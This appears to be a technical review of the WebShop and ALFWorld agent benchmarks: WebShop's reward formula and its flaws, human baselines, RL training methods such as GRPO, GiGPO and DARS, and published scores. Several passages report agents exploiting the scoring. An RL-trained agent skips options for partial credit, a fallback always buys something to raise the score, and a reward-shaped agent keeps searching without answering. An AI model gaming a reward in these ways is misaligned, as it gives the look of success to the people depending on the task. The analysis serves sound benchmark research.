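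The requests also make no use of customer reviews. Yang later asked 75 people to complete one shopping task in WebShop and say what useful information was missing. They mentioned ratings and reviews 53 times, similar products 41 times and frequently asked questions 37 times. Yang then added a reviews tab to the item page. But the existing requests were written without reviews in mind, so an agent has little reason to open the tab. Adding requests that depend on reviews would mean paying workers again.

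That cost also makes it harder to keep the store up to date. The catalogue covers one country's Amazon site, in English, at one point in time, and Yang warns that WebShop will become less relevant as real shops change. As a first step towards automating the work, Yang trained a language model on 2,000 examples to predict a product's attributes from its listing, and it was about 72% accurate. Yang left automatically writing whole requests to future work.

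## How WebShop scores a purchase

When the agent clicks "Buy", WebShop scores the purchase with a formula, without review by a person or language model. The formula compares the product and the selected options with the boxes that the writer of the request ticked.

### The formula

The reward $r$, as Yao and colleagues define it, amounts to

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{n_{\text{att}} + n_{\text{opt}} + p}{N_{\text{att}} + N_{\text{opt}} + 1}$$

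Here $N_{\text{att}}$ is the number of attributes in the request, and $n_{\text{att}}$ is how many of them are on the purchased product's hidden attribute list. $N_{\text{opt}}$ is the number of requested options, and $n_{\text{opt}}$ is how many of them the agent selected. The price term $p$ is 1 if the product's price is within the request's limit and 0 if it isn't. The multiplier $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the reward if the agent bought the wrong type of product.

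For a product of the right type, the reward is the share of the request's conditions that the purchase meets. Each attribute and option counts as one condition, as does the price limit.

The request for sneakers that are "good in rain weather" has four conditions: the attributes "waterproof" and "soft sole", the colour black and blue, and a price under $90. The table shows the scores some invented purchases would get.

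| Sneakers bought | Attributes met | Colour met | Price met | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waterproof, soft soles, black and blue, $80 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| waterproof, soft soles, black and blue, $95 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| waterproof, hard soles, red, $80 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| not waterproof, hard soles, red, $80 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

Only the first purchase is a success. The other three count as failures, although they earn partial credit.

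An agent gets some credit for almost any product of the right type within the price limit, and more credit when the request has few other conditions. If a request names one attribute and no options, meeting the price limit alone earns 0.5. In *webshop state reward pairs*, a public dataset of scored WebShop purchases, one buyer was supposed to find red popcorn boxes for a baby shower but bought striped popcorn buckets, earning 0.33 for the price alone. Another was supposed to find black ankle-strap flats in size 9 but bought open-toe sandals, earning 0.75 because the colour, size and price were right.

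The dataset also includes purchases that earned full marks even though the product was not the target. For a request for a fast 32 GB flash drive under $50, the product bought was an ADATA drive costing $21.92. Only 29% of the key words in its title also appear in the target's title, so it was evidently a different product, but it met every condition and scored 1.

Many listings give a price range, such as "$24.99 to $32.8". According to *ExpeL* (2023), which describes a method for agents to learn from past attempts, WebShop's original code picks both the product's price and the request's price limit at random from a range. A product near the limit could therefore pass in one run and fail in another. *ExpeL* used averages instead, so that repeated runs would be identical.

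### When the product is the wrong type

Yao and colleagues explain that the formula needs the multiplier $r_{\text{type}}$ because different types of product can share the same features. For example, butter and plant-based meat can both be "cruelty-free" and "non-GMO", and both can come in a pack of two. To set the multiplier, the software compares the purchased product and the target by their Amazon categories and by the overlap between the nouns and names in their titles.

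The paper's appendix gives a condition for the 0.5 multiplier that looks like a mistake. The condition is that the title overlap is above 0.2 and both the broad and the detailed category match. The target itself meets that condition, so an agent that bought it could never earn more than 0.5. Yang's thesis repeats the condition.

*ShopSimulator* (2026), a later shopping environment whose reward follows WebShop's implementation, has a more sensible rule. With $m$ for the title overlap, it amounts to this:

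$$r_{\text{type}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m = 0 \\ 0.1 & \text{if } 0 < m < 0.1 \\ 0.5 & \text{if } 0.1 \le m \le 0.2 \text{ and neither query nor category matches} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The query is apparently the sub-category name that Yao and colleagues searched for on Amazon when they collected the product. The categories match if the two products' category paths share at least two levels. ExpeL and *AgentBench* (2023), a collection of agent tests that includes WebShop, give equivalent rules. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) gives another version, in which the multiplier is 0.5 for any overlap from 0.1 to 0.2, even if the category matches.

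The scored purchases show which version the software uses, because the dataset records the multiplier and the values behind it.

| Purchase | Title overlap | Query match | Category match | WebShop paper | ShopSimulator rule | Overlap-only rule | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flash drive | 0.29 | yes | yes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| popcorn instead of popcorn salt | 0.125 | no | no | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
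| honey pine table | 0.125 | no | yes | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the ShopSimulator rule fits all three, so the error seems to be in the paper's text, not the software. Anyone who rebuilt the reward from the printed formula would get different scores.

Even the correct rule is a crude test of product type. A product of the right kind can lose nearly all its reward if the seller worded the title differently, because low title overlap outweighs a matching category. Yang describes a worker who wanted a lead-free birthday cake jar candle, bought a "Happy Birthday Candle" and earned 0.03. Meeting one condition out of three gives about that score after multiplying by 0.1, so the two titles probably shared less than a tenth of their key words, although both products were candles.

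### Task score and success rate

Researchers usually report the success rate alongside the task score, which is the average reward multiplied by 100. An agent that makes a perfect purchase half the time and gets no reward otherwise has a task score of 50 and a success rate of 50%. An agent that always meets half the conditions also has a task score of 50, but its success rate is 0%.

The simplest agent that Yao and colleagues tested pastes the whole request into the search box and buys the first result without selecting any options. Its task score is 45.6 and its success rate is 9.6%. The products it buys have about two thirds of the requested attributes, because the search engine matches words in the request, and most are within the price limit. But the agent can succeed only if the request names no option. Since an agent can reach a task score in the forties with hardly any shopping skill,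 the score is useful for measuring that skill only above this level.

The task score can also rise when the success rate does not. Reinforcement learning raised the task score of Yao and colleagues' imitation-trained agent from 59.9 to 62.4, while its success rate fell from 29.1% to 28.7%, a difference of two requests. The agent became better at finding products with the right attributes, type and price, but it selected fewer of the right options.

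An agent can raise its task score by always buying something, since an episode without a purchase earns zero. In *LASER*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a GPT-4 shopping agent that keeps a record of the products it has viewed and rejected, and buys one of them if it runs out of steps. This fallback raised the task score from 71.2 to 75.6 but the success rate only from 48.4% to 50.0%. It makes sense in WebShop, where a bad purchase scores no worse than buying nothing, but a real customer might prefer no delivery to a wrong one.

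Some recent papers report scores in more detail. *T²PO* (2026), which presents a reinforcement-learning method, gives separate scores for title, type, attributes and options, making it easier to see what an agent gets wrong. It also defines the task score as 10 times the average reward rather than 100 times, so its task scores can't be compared directly with those in papers that multiply by 100.

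### Checking the reward against human judgment

Yao and colleagues tested the formula by rescoring 200 human shopping attempts by hand, 100 from average workers and 100 from the best. They did not look at the automatic scores until they had finished. They used the same formula but gave credit for synonyms and similar wording, so "easy carry" in a listing matched "lightweight" in a request. Choosing blue still earned no credit if the request said cyan and cyan was available.

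| Shoppers | Automatic score | Score by hand | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workers | 74.9 | 76.3 | 0.856 |
| Expert workers | 81.5 | 89.9 | 0.773 |

The hand score was never lower than the automatic one, and Yao and colleagues conclude that the automatic reward is a reasonably close lower bound on performance. That is fair for the average workers, but for the experts the reward is 8.4 points too low. Yang's thesis gives the average workers' automatic score as 72.4 in one chapter and 74.9 in the appendix, so the gap between their hand and automatic scores may be slightly larger.

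A likely reason is that careful shoppers more often find a suitable product whose listing uses different words, while a careless purchase tends to be wrong under either scoring method. The reward therefore understates the gap between good and mediocre shoppers. Experts lead by 13.6 points when people score the purchases but by only 6.6 when the formula does. The reward may also understate gaps between agents, although this check covered only human purchases.

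The experts lost points only on attributes and options. In one case, the request was for a honey pine table that is easy to assemble. The buyer chose one with "(Honey Pine)" in its title, but the page had no button for that colour, so the option earned nothing and the reward was 0.33. In another case, the request was for "some kosher sea salt" and the buyer chose a product called "Gourmet Kosher Sea Salt", but the hidden attribute didn't match and the reward was 0.5.

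"Lower bound" is too strong, though, because the changes made when scoring by hand mostly added points. The check was therefore unlikely to find rewards that were too high, and these do occur. One request in the dataset is for a large "o neck" blouse with short sleeves. The buyer chose a top with "V Neck" in its title and earned a reward of 1. Either the writer of the request did not tick the neckline, or the listing mentions both kinds.

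### The revised reward

WebShop's creators then changed the scoring. Their follow-up workshop paper, *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, describes a reward that recognises synonyms and similar wording. It also searches all of a product's text, so "organic" in the title counts even if it isn't one of the options. The expert attempts average 87.7 under the revised reward, much closer to the 89.9 they average when scored by hand. Yang reports that the revised reward did not exceed the hand score in any of the 200 attempts. Most of the remaining errors came from numbers written in different ways ("three" and "3") and from matching synonyms without considering context, such as treating "blue" as an emotion.

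The revision improves how the software reads a listing but adds nothing to what it scores. The ratings, reviews and answers to common questions that Yang's 75 survey participants missed still don't affect the reward. Later work has often kept the original formula anyway. AgentBench uses it, and T²PO defines success as the first paper does. Keeping the original formula makes new results easier to compare with old ones but also keeps a known error.

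### Failures that may be successes

The error matters most for the success rate, because a perfect purchase counts as a failure if a single synonym is missed. Ma and colleagues examined 30 of their agent's failures by hand. In 12, the agent did not retrieve a suitable product, and in nine it overlooked a detail. In the other nine, Ma and colleagues thought the purchase met the request and should have earned full reward.

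If the same share of all the agent's failures were really successes, its success rate would be about 65% instead of 50%. This estimate is rough because, with only 30 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a sixth to almost half, and because Ma and colleagues were judging their own agent.

Other agent benchmarks have similar problems. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of failures in five of them, in which 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In most of these cases the scoring program had rejected an acceptable result, and in the rest the task was broken. There seems to be no comparable audit of WebShop's 500 test requests.

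Some of WebShop's requests look faulty. One in the dataset of scored purchases asks for window film "in the color 91768059675860000", presumably a seller's stock code. Agents also make mistakes with ordinary colours. *HarnessX* (2026), which describes a system that automatically improves the software around an agent, attributes 17% of its WebShop failures to colour matching, such as an agent treating "wine" and "red" as incompatible. These mistakes come from the same difficulty of deciding when two labels mean the same thing.

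### How well people do

Yao and colleagues recruited 13 workers who had averaged more than 0.75 on five practice tasks, and called the best seven experts. Eight of the 13, including five experts, attempted the test requests. The eight had a task score of 75.5 and a success rate of 50.0%, while the five experts alone had a task score of 82.1 and a success rate of 59.6%. Individual success rates ranged from 10% to 69.5%.

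The expert figure is a poor guide to the best possible result, though later papers often use it as the human level. Ma and colleagues, for example, list it in the last row of their results table, after their own agent's 50.0%.

One problem is that some workers were impatient. They were paid $0.70 per attempt whatever they scored, so they had little reason to keep looking. Yang gives the example of a worker who was supposed to find a stained glass wall lamp with a bronze finish, but searched once, opened one product, chose a size and bought it, for a reward of 0.33. Experts were more likely to go back and search again.

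The other problem is exact wording, which lowered the experts' task score by 8.4 points in the check by hand. Some of the purchases counted in their 40.4% failure rate were probably fine. But better purchases were often available too. Yao and colleagues' program with access to the hidden attributes succeeded on 85.4% of the requests, although Yang's lower figures for a similar program would leave much less room for improvement.

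An agent with a success rate of 65% would therefore have beaten the average of five paid workers, but not the best individual worker.

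## How agents are trained in the two environments

The ALFWorld and WebShop teams each tried to train an agent by reinforcement learning (RL) alone. Neither attempt worked, and both teams turned to imitation learning instead. RL became the usual method in these environments only after researchers could start from language models that already completed some of the tasks.

### Why reinforcement learning failed at first

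Shridhar and colleagues first tried an RL agent in ALFWorld that had to write each command token by token. Random tokens hardly ever form a valid command, and the agent earned a reward only when it finished a chore, so it had almost no successes to learn from.

The ALFWorld team switched to DAgger, a method in which an expert corrects the learner during the learner's own episodes. The expert is a program that splits each chore into subgoals. For putting a hot mug in a cabinet, the subgoals are finding the mug, picking it up, finding the microwave, heating the mug, finding the cabinet and putting the mug inside. At every step of a training episode, the software records what the expert would do, and the network learns to produce that command. The expert's assistance falls from 100% to 1% over 50,000 episodes, so the learner's own choices lead to more and more of the recorded situations.

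If the learner tries to put the mug into a closed cabinet and gets the reply "Nothing happens," the expert's next action is to open the cabinet. A fixed set of expert demonstrations would not include this situation, because the expert always opens the cabinet first.

When both agents always used their most probable command, the DAgger agent completed 19% of the seen test games and 22% of the unseen ones, while an identical network that copied fixed demonstrations completed 10% and 9%. But among agents trained on a single task type, the one that copied demonstrations did better on Clean & Place in unseen rooms (42% against 26%), though that set has only 31 games.

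DAgger needs an expert that can respond to any situation. Such an expert is easy to program for ALFWorld, where a few rules cover every chore, but much harder for a shop with over a million products. Yao and colleagues therefore trained their WebShop agent, which combines two existing language models, on recordings of 1,012 human shopping episodes. BART, which turns one text into another, learned to write search queries from 1,421 pairs of requests and human queries. BERT, which turns text into numerical representations, learned to choose buttons from 9,558 human choices.

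They then continued with RL, but only for the part that chooses. Earlier work suggested that RL can make a model's language drift, so they kept BART fixed and let the agent choose among its ten best queries. For each action $a_t$ on a page $o_t$, training minimised

$$-\left(R_t - V(o_t)\right)\log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the discounted reward that followed and $V(o_t)$ is a learned estimate of the reward to expect from that page. An action becomes more likely if the purchase turns out better than expected.

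An agent trained by RL without the imitation stage did worse than the simple rule of buying the first search result. Adding RL after the imitation stage raised the task score but not the success rate. The average episode shrank from 9.4 pages to 4.8 (4.5 elsewhere in the paper), and the share of requested options that the agent selected fell from 45.2% to 38.9%.

WebShop's partial credit may explain this. An agent that opens a suitable product and buys it immediately earns the credit for attributes and price, but needs another correct click to earn credit for each option. Yao and colleagues describe the agent as greedier and less exploratory after RL, and suggest giving it a bonus for exploring.

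### Starting from a language model

Yao and colleagues also tested how much BERT's earlier training on ordinary text helped their agent. When they started the button-choosing model from random values instead, the imitation agent's success rate fell by nearly two thirds.

Later language models could do far more before any training in the environments, as ReAct-style prompting had shown by late 2022. Such a model can already write a valid command and predict that lettuce is in the fridge, so some of its first attempts in RL succeed.

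Training can start from a low success rate. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model from Alibaba. Before training, the version with 1.5 billion parameters completed 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 5.2% of WebShop tasks, and the version with 7 billion completed 14.8% and 7.8%. If every ALFWorld task were equally hard, eight attempts at one task would include at least one success 28% of the time for the smaller model and 72% for the larger. The real shares are probably lower because successes cluster on the easy tasks, but each model still has some successes to learn from.

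Part of this head start comes from the prompt, which lists the admissible actions. Shridhar and colleagues' RL agent had no such help.

More recent models start from a much higher level. In *STATE2STATE*, Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured average ALFWorld success rates of 34% for the untrained 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 75% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Some weaker models still face the old obstacle. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 models could not produce valid trajectories during RL, so the researchers first had to train them on part of an existing agent dataset.

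### GRPO: comparing whole attempts

Many current methods build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular for training models on mathematics problems. The agent makes $N$ attempts at the same task from the same starting point. Each attempt $\tau_i$ ends with a total reward $R(\tau_i)$, and its advantage is

$$A^E(\tau_i) = \frac{R(\tau_i) - \text{mean}\left(R(\tau_1), \ldots, R(\tau_N)\right)}{\text{std}\left(R(\tau_1), \ldots, R(\tau_N)\right)}$$

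where std is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. If all eight attempts have the same result, the task teaches the agent nothing in that round.

Training then adjusts the model to increase

$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right)$$

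averaged over all the actions. The ratio $\rho$ is the action's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when the agent took it. The clip function keeps $\rho$ within a narrow band around 1, which removes the incentive to change a probability too far in one round. A further penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour.

The main alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward from each situation. GRPO uses the group's average reward as its baseline instead, which saves the memory and computation a critic needs. In Feng and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld, GRPO beat PPO with the small model (72.8% against 54.4%), but PPO was slightly ahead with the larger one (80.4% against 77.6%).

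In their set-up, which is typical of this research, each round has eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, so 150 rounds make 19,200 episodes. A round of ALFWorld training with the small model takes about six minutes on two high-end graphics processors, so the whole run takes around 15 hours. A success scores 10, a failure scores 0, and each invalid action subtracts 0.1. They use the same scheme for WebShop, so training gives no partial credit, and a purchase with one option missing scores no higher than buying the wrong product. This removes one incentive that may have led Yao and colleagues' agent to skip options.

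GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, which is a weakness in long tasks. If an agent walks to the fridge for no reason, then finds the lettuce on the table and finishes the chore, training makes the useless walk more likely too. If an agent gives nine good commands and then a bad one that makes the attempt fail, training makes all ten less likely. These errors partly cancel out over many attempts, because useful actions appear more often in successes than in failures, but longer tasks require more attempts.

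Long episodes can also make the model's input too long. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies GRPO to the whole episode as one continuous text and gives every token the same advantage. An ALFWorld episode can last 50 steps and exceed 20,000 tokens, so Feng and colleagues instead write a new prompt for each step, with only the last two observations and actions. This keeps the input short, but the agent can no longer see which cabinets it searched five steps ago.

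Agents can also get worse during training. In simple puzzle environments, Wang and colleagues found that agents improved at first and then collapsed into repeating the same phrases and choices, a pattern they call the Echo Trap. Rewards within a group often became nearly identical before performance dropped. Training only on the tasks with the most varied results delayed the collapse or, in some runs, prevented it. Their WebShop agent did not collapse, probably because its language model already did fairly well on WebShop before training.

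### GiGPO: comparing actions from the same state

Feng and colleagues' method, Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), keeps GRPO's comparison between whole attempts and adds one between single actions. When an agent attempts the same task eight times, it often returns to the same state, such as a particular results page or a closed fridge. GiGPO collects all the actions the agent took from that state and compares what followed.

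For an action at step $t$ of attempt $i$, the method first computes the discounted return from that step onwards:

$$R_t^{(i)} = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k^{(i)}$$

Here $r_k^{(i)}$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, set to 0.95. If $G(s)$ is the set of returns for all the actions taken from state $s$, the step-level advantage is

$$A^S\left(a_t^{(i)}\right) = \frac{R_t^{(i)} - \text{mean}\left(G(s)\right)}{\text{std}\left(G(s)\right)}$$

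The final advantage adds the two comparisons, with a weight $\omega$ that Feng and colleagues set to 1:

$$A\left(a_t^{(i)}\right) = A^E(\tau_i) + \omega\, A^S\left(a_t^{(i)}\right)$$

GiGPO needs no extra attempts and no critic, because it only sorts actions the agent has already taken. In a timed ALFWorld run, the extra calculation took 0.54 seconds of a 363-second round, or about 0.15%. The paper gives this share as less than 0.002%, apparently because of a misplaced percent sign.

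### A worked example with four attempts

Suppose an agent makes four attempts to buy a shirt, and three of them reach the same results page. In attempt 1, the agent chooses product A and buys it at the next step. In attempt 2, it chooses product B, opens the description and goes back to the item page. It then buys the product, three steps after leaving the results page. In attempt 3, it clicks "Next" and never finds a suitable shirt. Attempt 4 starts with a different query, leads to other pages and also fails. Both purchases are perfect and earn a reward of 1.

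Two of the four attempts succeed, so the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The attempt-level advantages are +1 for the successes and −1 for the failures.

On the shared results page, the return is 0.95 for choosing product A, 0.95³ = 0.857 for choosing product B, and 0 for clicking "Next". The three returns have a mean of 0.602 and a standard deviation of 0.428.

| Attempt | Action on the shared page | Attempt-level advantage | Return | Step-level advantage | Total |
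|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | choose product A | +1 | 0.95 | +0.81 | +1.81 |
| 2 | choose product B | +1 | 0.857 | +0.60 | +1.60 |
| 3 | click "Next" | −1 | 0 | −1.41 | −2.41 |
| 4 | (not on this page) | −1 | | | |

GRPO would use only the attempt-level column, which scores choosing A and choosing B equally and scores clicking "Next" no lower than any other action in the failed attempts. GiGPO gives "Next" the lowest score of the choices on this page.

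It also ranks A above B, although both products were perfect, because the agent read B's description before buying, which delayed the reward. The effect is much stronger on B's item page, which the agent visited twice, first choosing "Description" (return 0.9025) and later "Buy" (return 1). With only two returns in the set, dividing by the standard deviation turns this small gap into advantages of −1 and +1. Adding the attempt-level advantage gives "Description" a total of 0 and "Buy" a total of 2. Training therefore doesn't reinforce checking a product before buying it, even in an attempt where the agent checked and succeeded.

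Feng and colleagues also tested a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example, this would shrink the two item-page advantages to −0.05 and +0.05. They tried it for a different reason: dividing gives too much weight to tasks where nearly all attempts have the same result. The simpler version tended to do better on the harder tasks, including WebShop, but the two versions performed similarly overall.

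### What GiGPO gains and what it relies on

After the same number of training rounds, the small model had a success rate of 86.7% on ALFWorld and 67.4% on WebShop with the better version of GiGPO, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% with GRPO. The larger model reached 90.8% on ALFWorld and 75.2% on WebShop with GiGPO, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% with GRPO. These are averages over three training runs.

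When Feng and colleagues removed the attempt-level comparison, success fell substantially on every task they tested. Removing the step-level comparison lowered success most on the demanding tasks, such as cooling an object, fetching two objects and shopping.

The step-level comparison seems to do more than speed up learning, because GRPO still scored below GiGPO after longer training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained the larger model for 500 rounds instead of 150. GRPO reached 87.4% on ALFWorld and GiGPO reached 98.1%, but each figure comes from a single training run.

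GiGPO works only if states recur exactly. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct states in a group of attempts occurred more than once. Early in training, about a fifth of them occurred at least ten times, mostly because the agent was going in circles or repeating invalid commands. By round 140, most states occurred six to eight times. Since the agent made eight attempts per task, this suggests it was taking much the same route each time.

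Repeated states are easy to get in a deterministic simulator, where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. On a live shopping site, a changed price or a new advertisement could make two visits to the same page look different. If no state recurs, the step-level advantage is zero everywhere and GiGPO becomes plain GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states instead of identical ones, but leave this to future work.

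Conversely, two situations can look identical without being equivalent. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an ALFWorld example in which the agent stands empty-handed at the same countertop before and after moving an object that the task requires. Actions on the second visit are more likely to lead to success simply because more of the work is already done.

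MCGPO compares two actions only if the agent had made the same progress on the task when it took each one. It also splits the eight attempts into two halves, taking the pair of actions from one half and using the other to judge which action tends to end in success. If that evidence comes from only a few attempts, MCGPO gives the comparison less weight.

With Qwen2.5, MCGPO improved on a strong earlier method by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. The 0.5-point gain, on WebShop with the 7-billion-parameter model, is far smaller than the standard deviation of 5 points between MCGPO's training runs. With two Qwen3 models, the WebShop gains were larger, at 4 and 5 points. But on WebShop, MCGPO measures progress with information from the scoring program, such as how many of the requested attributes a product matches. A real shop has no such program, so anyone training an agent there would need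 another way to measure progress.

### Crediting good steps in failed attempts

Under GiGPO, every action in a failed attempt has a return of about zero. If an agent finds the right shirt but doesn't select the size, choosing the shirt gets about the same return as clicking on an unrelated product. Several methods from 2026 are designed to recover the useful parts of such attempts.

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does this without any extra source of information. It merges all the attempts at a task into one map, in which each state appears once and each action is a link to the next state. It then uses the map to estimate $\Phi(s)$, the probability of eventually succeeding from state $s$. $\Phi(s)$ is 1 at a success and 0 at a failure. For any other state, it is the average $\Phi$ of the states that the agent's actions led to, weighted by how often the agent took each action,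 with a small discount so that detours lower the estimate.

The credit for an action that leads from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$\log \Phi(s') - \log \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the estimate is 0.5 for a results page and 0.9 for a shirt's item page. Choosing the shirt then earns log(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, even if the attempt later fails because of the size. Choosing a product whose page has an estimate of 0.25 earns −0.69.

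Bayes' rule gives a statistical argument for this formula. It implies that $\Phi(s')/\Phi(s)$ is also the probability of the action among attempts that succeed from $s$, divided by its probability among all attempts from $s$. In the example, successful attempts include that choice 1.8 times as often as attempts in general. Earlier methods that used this ratio needed to estimate it with another model or another pass through the same model.

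The argument assumes that actions have fixed results and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. The second assumption is only roughly true in ALFWorld, where an agent that is at the fridge on step 48 has a much worse chance than one that is there on step 5. Still, Zhu and colleagues report ALFWorld success rates up to 24.6 points higher than GRPO's and up to 4.7 points higher than the best earlier step-level method's.

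Chen and colleagues' method, Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping (DARS), uses the meaning of the task instead of statistics about states. It breaks a task into conditions and records which of them depend on others. In a request for a lotion of a certain size and scent below a certain price, size and scent depend on having the right type of product, while price doesn't depend on any other condition. A language model reads each finished attempt and marks the steps at which the agent met, broke or repaired a condition.

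From these marks, a formula calculates the agent's progress after each step:

$$\Phi_G(t) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} S_i(t)\, e^{-\lambda d_i(t)}$$

$M$ is the number of conditions, and $S_i(t)$ is 1 if condition $i$ is currently met and 0 if not. The distance $d_i(t)$ is the number of links from condition $i$ back to the nearest broken condition it depends on. If none of the conditions it depends on is broken, condition $i$ keeps its full weight. The reward for a step is the change in progress, usually capped.

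Suppose the agent has met all four conditions, so its progress is 1, and then switches from the lotion to a body wash of the same size and scent. The product type now counts for 0, size and scent count for $e^{-1} = 0.37$ each (with $\lambda = 1$), and price still counts for 1, so progress falls to 0.43. Before the cap and other adjustments, the switch earns −0.57 and going back to the lotion earns +0.57, so the agent gains no net reward by switching back and forth.

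The dependencies between conditions affect how often the agent succeeds. When Chen and colleagues arranged WebShop's conditions in a single chain, in the order the agent dealt with them, the success rate fell from 63.2% to 49.0%. When they stopped reducing the weight of conditions that depend on a broken one, the small model's success rate on ALFWorld fell from 92.0% to 86.0%.

How much DARS adds to GiGPO depends on the model and how long it trains. After 500 rounds on ALFWorld, the small model reached 96.9% with DARS and 86.9% without it, while the larger model reached 98.6% with DARS and 98.1% without it. On WebShop, DARS put the small model five points ahead after 150 rounds, but GiGPO alone had caught up by round 200. The larger model gained 4.2 points when a finished GiGPO agent continued training with DARS, and 2.7 points when it continued with GiGPO alone for equally long, so most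 of the gain seems to come from the extra training.

DARS also depends on a language model to judge the agent's steps, which makes each round somewhat slower (340–420 seconds, against 270–400 for GiGPO). Rewards for progress can also distract the agent from the goal. In a question-answering task that Chen and colleagues tested, an agent with only these step rewards added eventually kept searching without answering, so they had to add further rewards for committing to an answer.

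### Learning how the environment behaves

All these methods need tasks with a scoring rule. Lei and colleagues' method, State2State, adds an earlier stage of training for which nobody has to write instructions or a scoring rule. A program first takes random valid actions in the environment and records the observations, some of which become targets. The agent starts where the program started and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches an observation whose text matches the target's. This gives the agent practice in opening, moving and heating things.

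After this stage, Lei and colleagues trained the agents on the ordinary ALFWorld tasks with a GRPO-based method. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 92% over the seen and unseen games, compared with 86% for RL alone, and the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 97%, up from 92%. The agents with the extra stage had more training, so the comparison doesn't show that the stage is a better use of the same amount of training. Like GiGPO, the method relies on repeatable states. Lei and colleagues replayed each candidate target three times and kept only those that came out the same every time.

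*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains an agent to predict the results of its actions. The reward depends on how close each prediction is in meaning to the real result, as measured by a separate model that turns texts into numbers. A prediction that the fridge "has an egg in it" can therefore score well even if the game's wording is different. This training significantly improved ALFWorld performance over the untrained model without any reward for completing tasks.

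### Training inside an imitation of the environment

A model that predicts an environment's replies accurately enough can be used in place of the environment. Shridhar and colleagues suggested this in 2020 as a way to build text simulators for new settings without writing out all the rules.

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DreamGym, which uses a language model to simulate the environment. This simulator is trained on recorded trajectories, to which another model has added explanations of why each action led to its result. During RL, the simulator receives the task, the history of the episode, the agent's latest action and a few similar examples from earlier episodes. It reasons about what should happen, then writes the next observation and the reward. For a shopping site, it writes a plain list of the products and buttons instead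 of the page's full code.

The simulator also creates new tasks by varying existing ones. It starts from tasks that the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails, because group-based methods need attempts with different outcomes to compare.

In environments where ordinary RL is possible but takes a lot of resources, agents trained only in DreamGym matched agents trained with GRPO and PPO in the real environment. On WebArena, a set of working websites for testing agents that is poorly suited to RL, DreamGym beat all other methods by over 30%. Agents trained first in DreamGym and then in the real environment did over 40% better than agents trained only in the real one, with less than a tenth of the real interaction. Needing less real interaction could matter a great deal for live websites, where episodes are slow and some actions are irreversible. ALFWorld and WebShop already run on an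 ordinary computer with few resources, so reducing real interaction helps less there, but researchers can use them to check an imitation against the original.

Chen and colleagues argue that a training environment doesn't have to be perfectly realistic, as long as the experience is varied and actions have sensible consequences. Some errors would still harm training. A simulator that drew on general knowledge of kitchens might require the agent to put a mug inside the microwave before heating it, and so teach it a routine that wastes steps in ALFWorld. If the simulator wrongly reported success, RL would reinforce the actions that led to that result.

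In 2026, Deshpande tried to make the simulators more faithful by using masked diffusion models, which start with blanks and fill them in using the text on both sides. Ordinary language models write from left to right, so they can't adjust the start of an observation to fit what comes later. Deshpande argues that this makes errors more likely and the simulator harder to steer, because the parts of a room's description depend on one another.

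*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends the idea to simulated command lines, software interfaces and app screens. It cites evidence that further training makes a language model a much more accurate simulator, but that the improvement depends on how complex the environment is and how varied the behaviour in the recorded trajectories is. The need for varied behaviour complicates RL, because an untrained agent does many things that a competent one never would, and recordings of successful episodes contain few examples of what follows such actions.

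## What scores have been reached and whether they can be compared

Published success rates have risen from 40% to almost 99% in ALFWorld, and from 29% to almost 89% in WebShop. The highest scores from late 2026 come from two training methods, DARS and GACA. DARS, by Chen and colleagues, rewards progress on a task's conditions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which keeps GiGPO's two comparisons (between whole attempts, and between actions from the same state) but gives the second more weight at steps where the model's response was improbable.

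| Year | Agent | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | the ALFWorld team's agent, trained by imitation | 40% | |
| 2022 | the WebShop team's agent, trained by imitation | | 29.1% |
| 2022 | ReAct, a prompted model | 71% | 40.0% |
| 2023 | LASER, prompted GPT-4 | | 50.0% |
| 2025 | GiGPO, 7 billion parameters | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| 2026 | GACA, 7 billion parameters | 98.2% | 83.6% |
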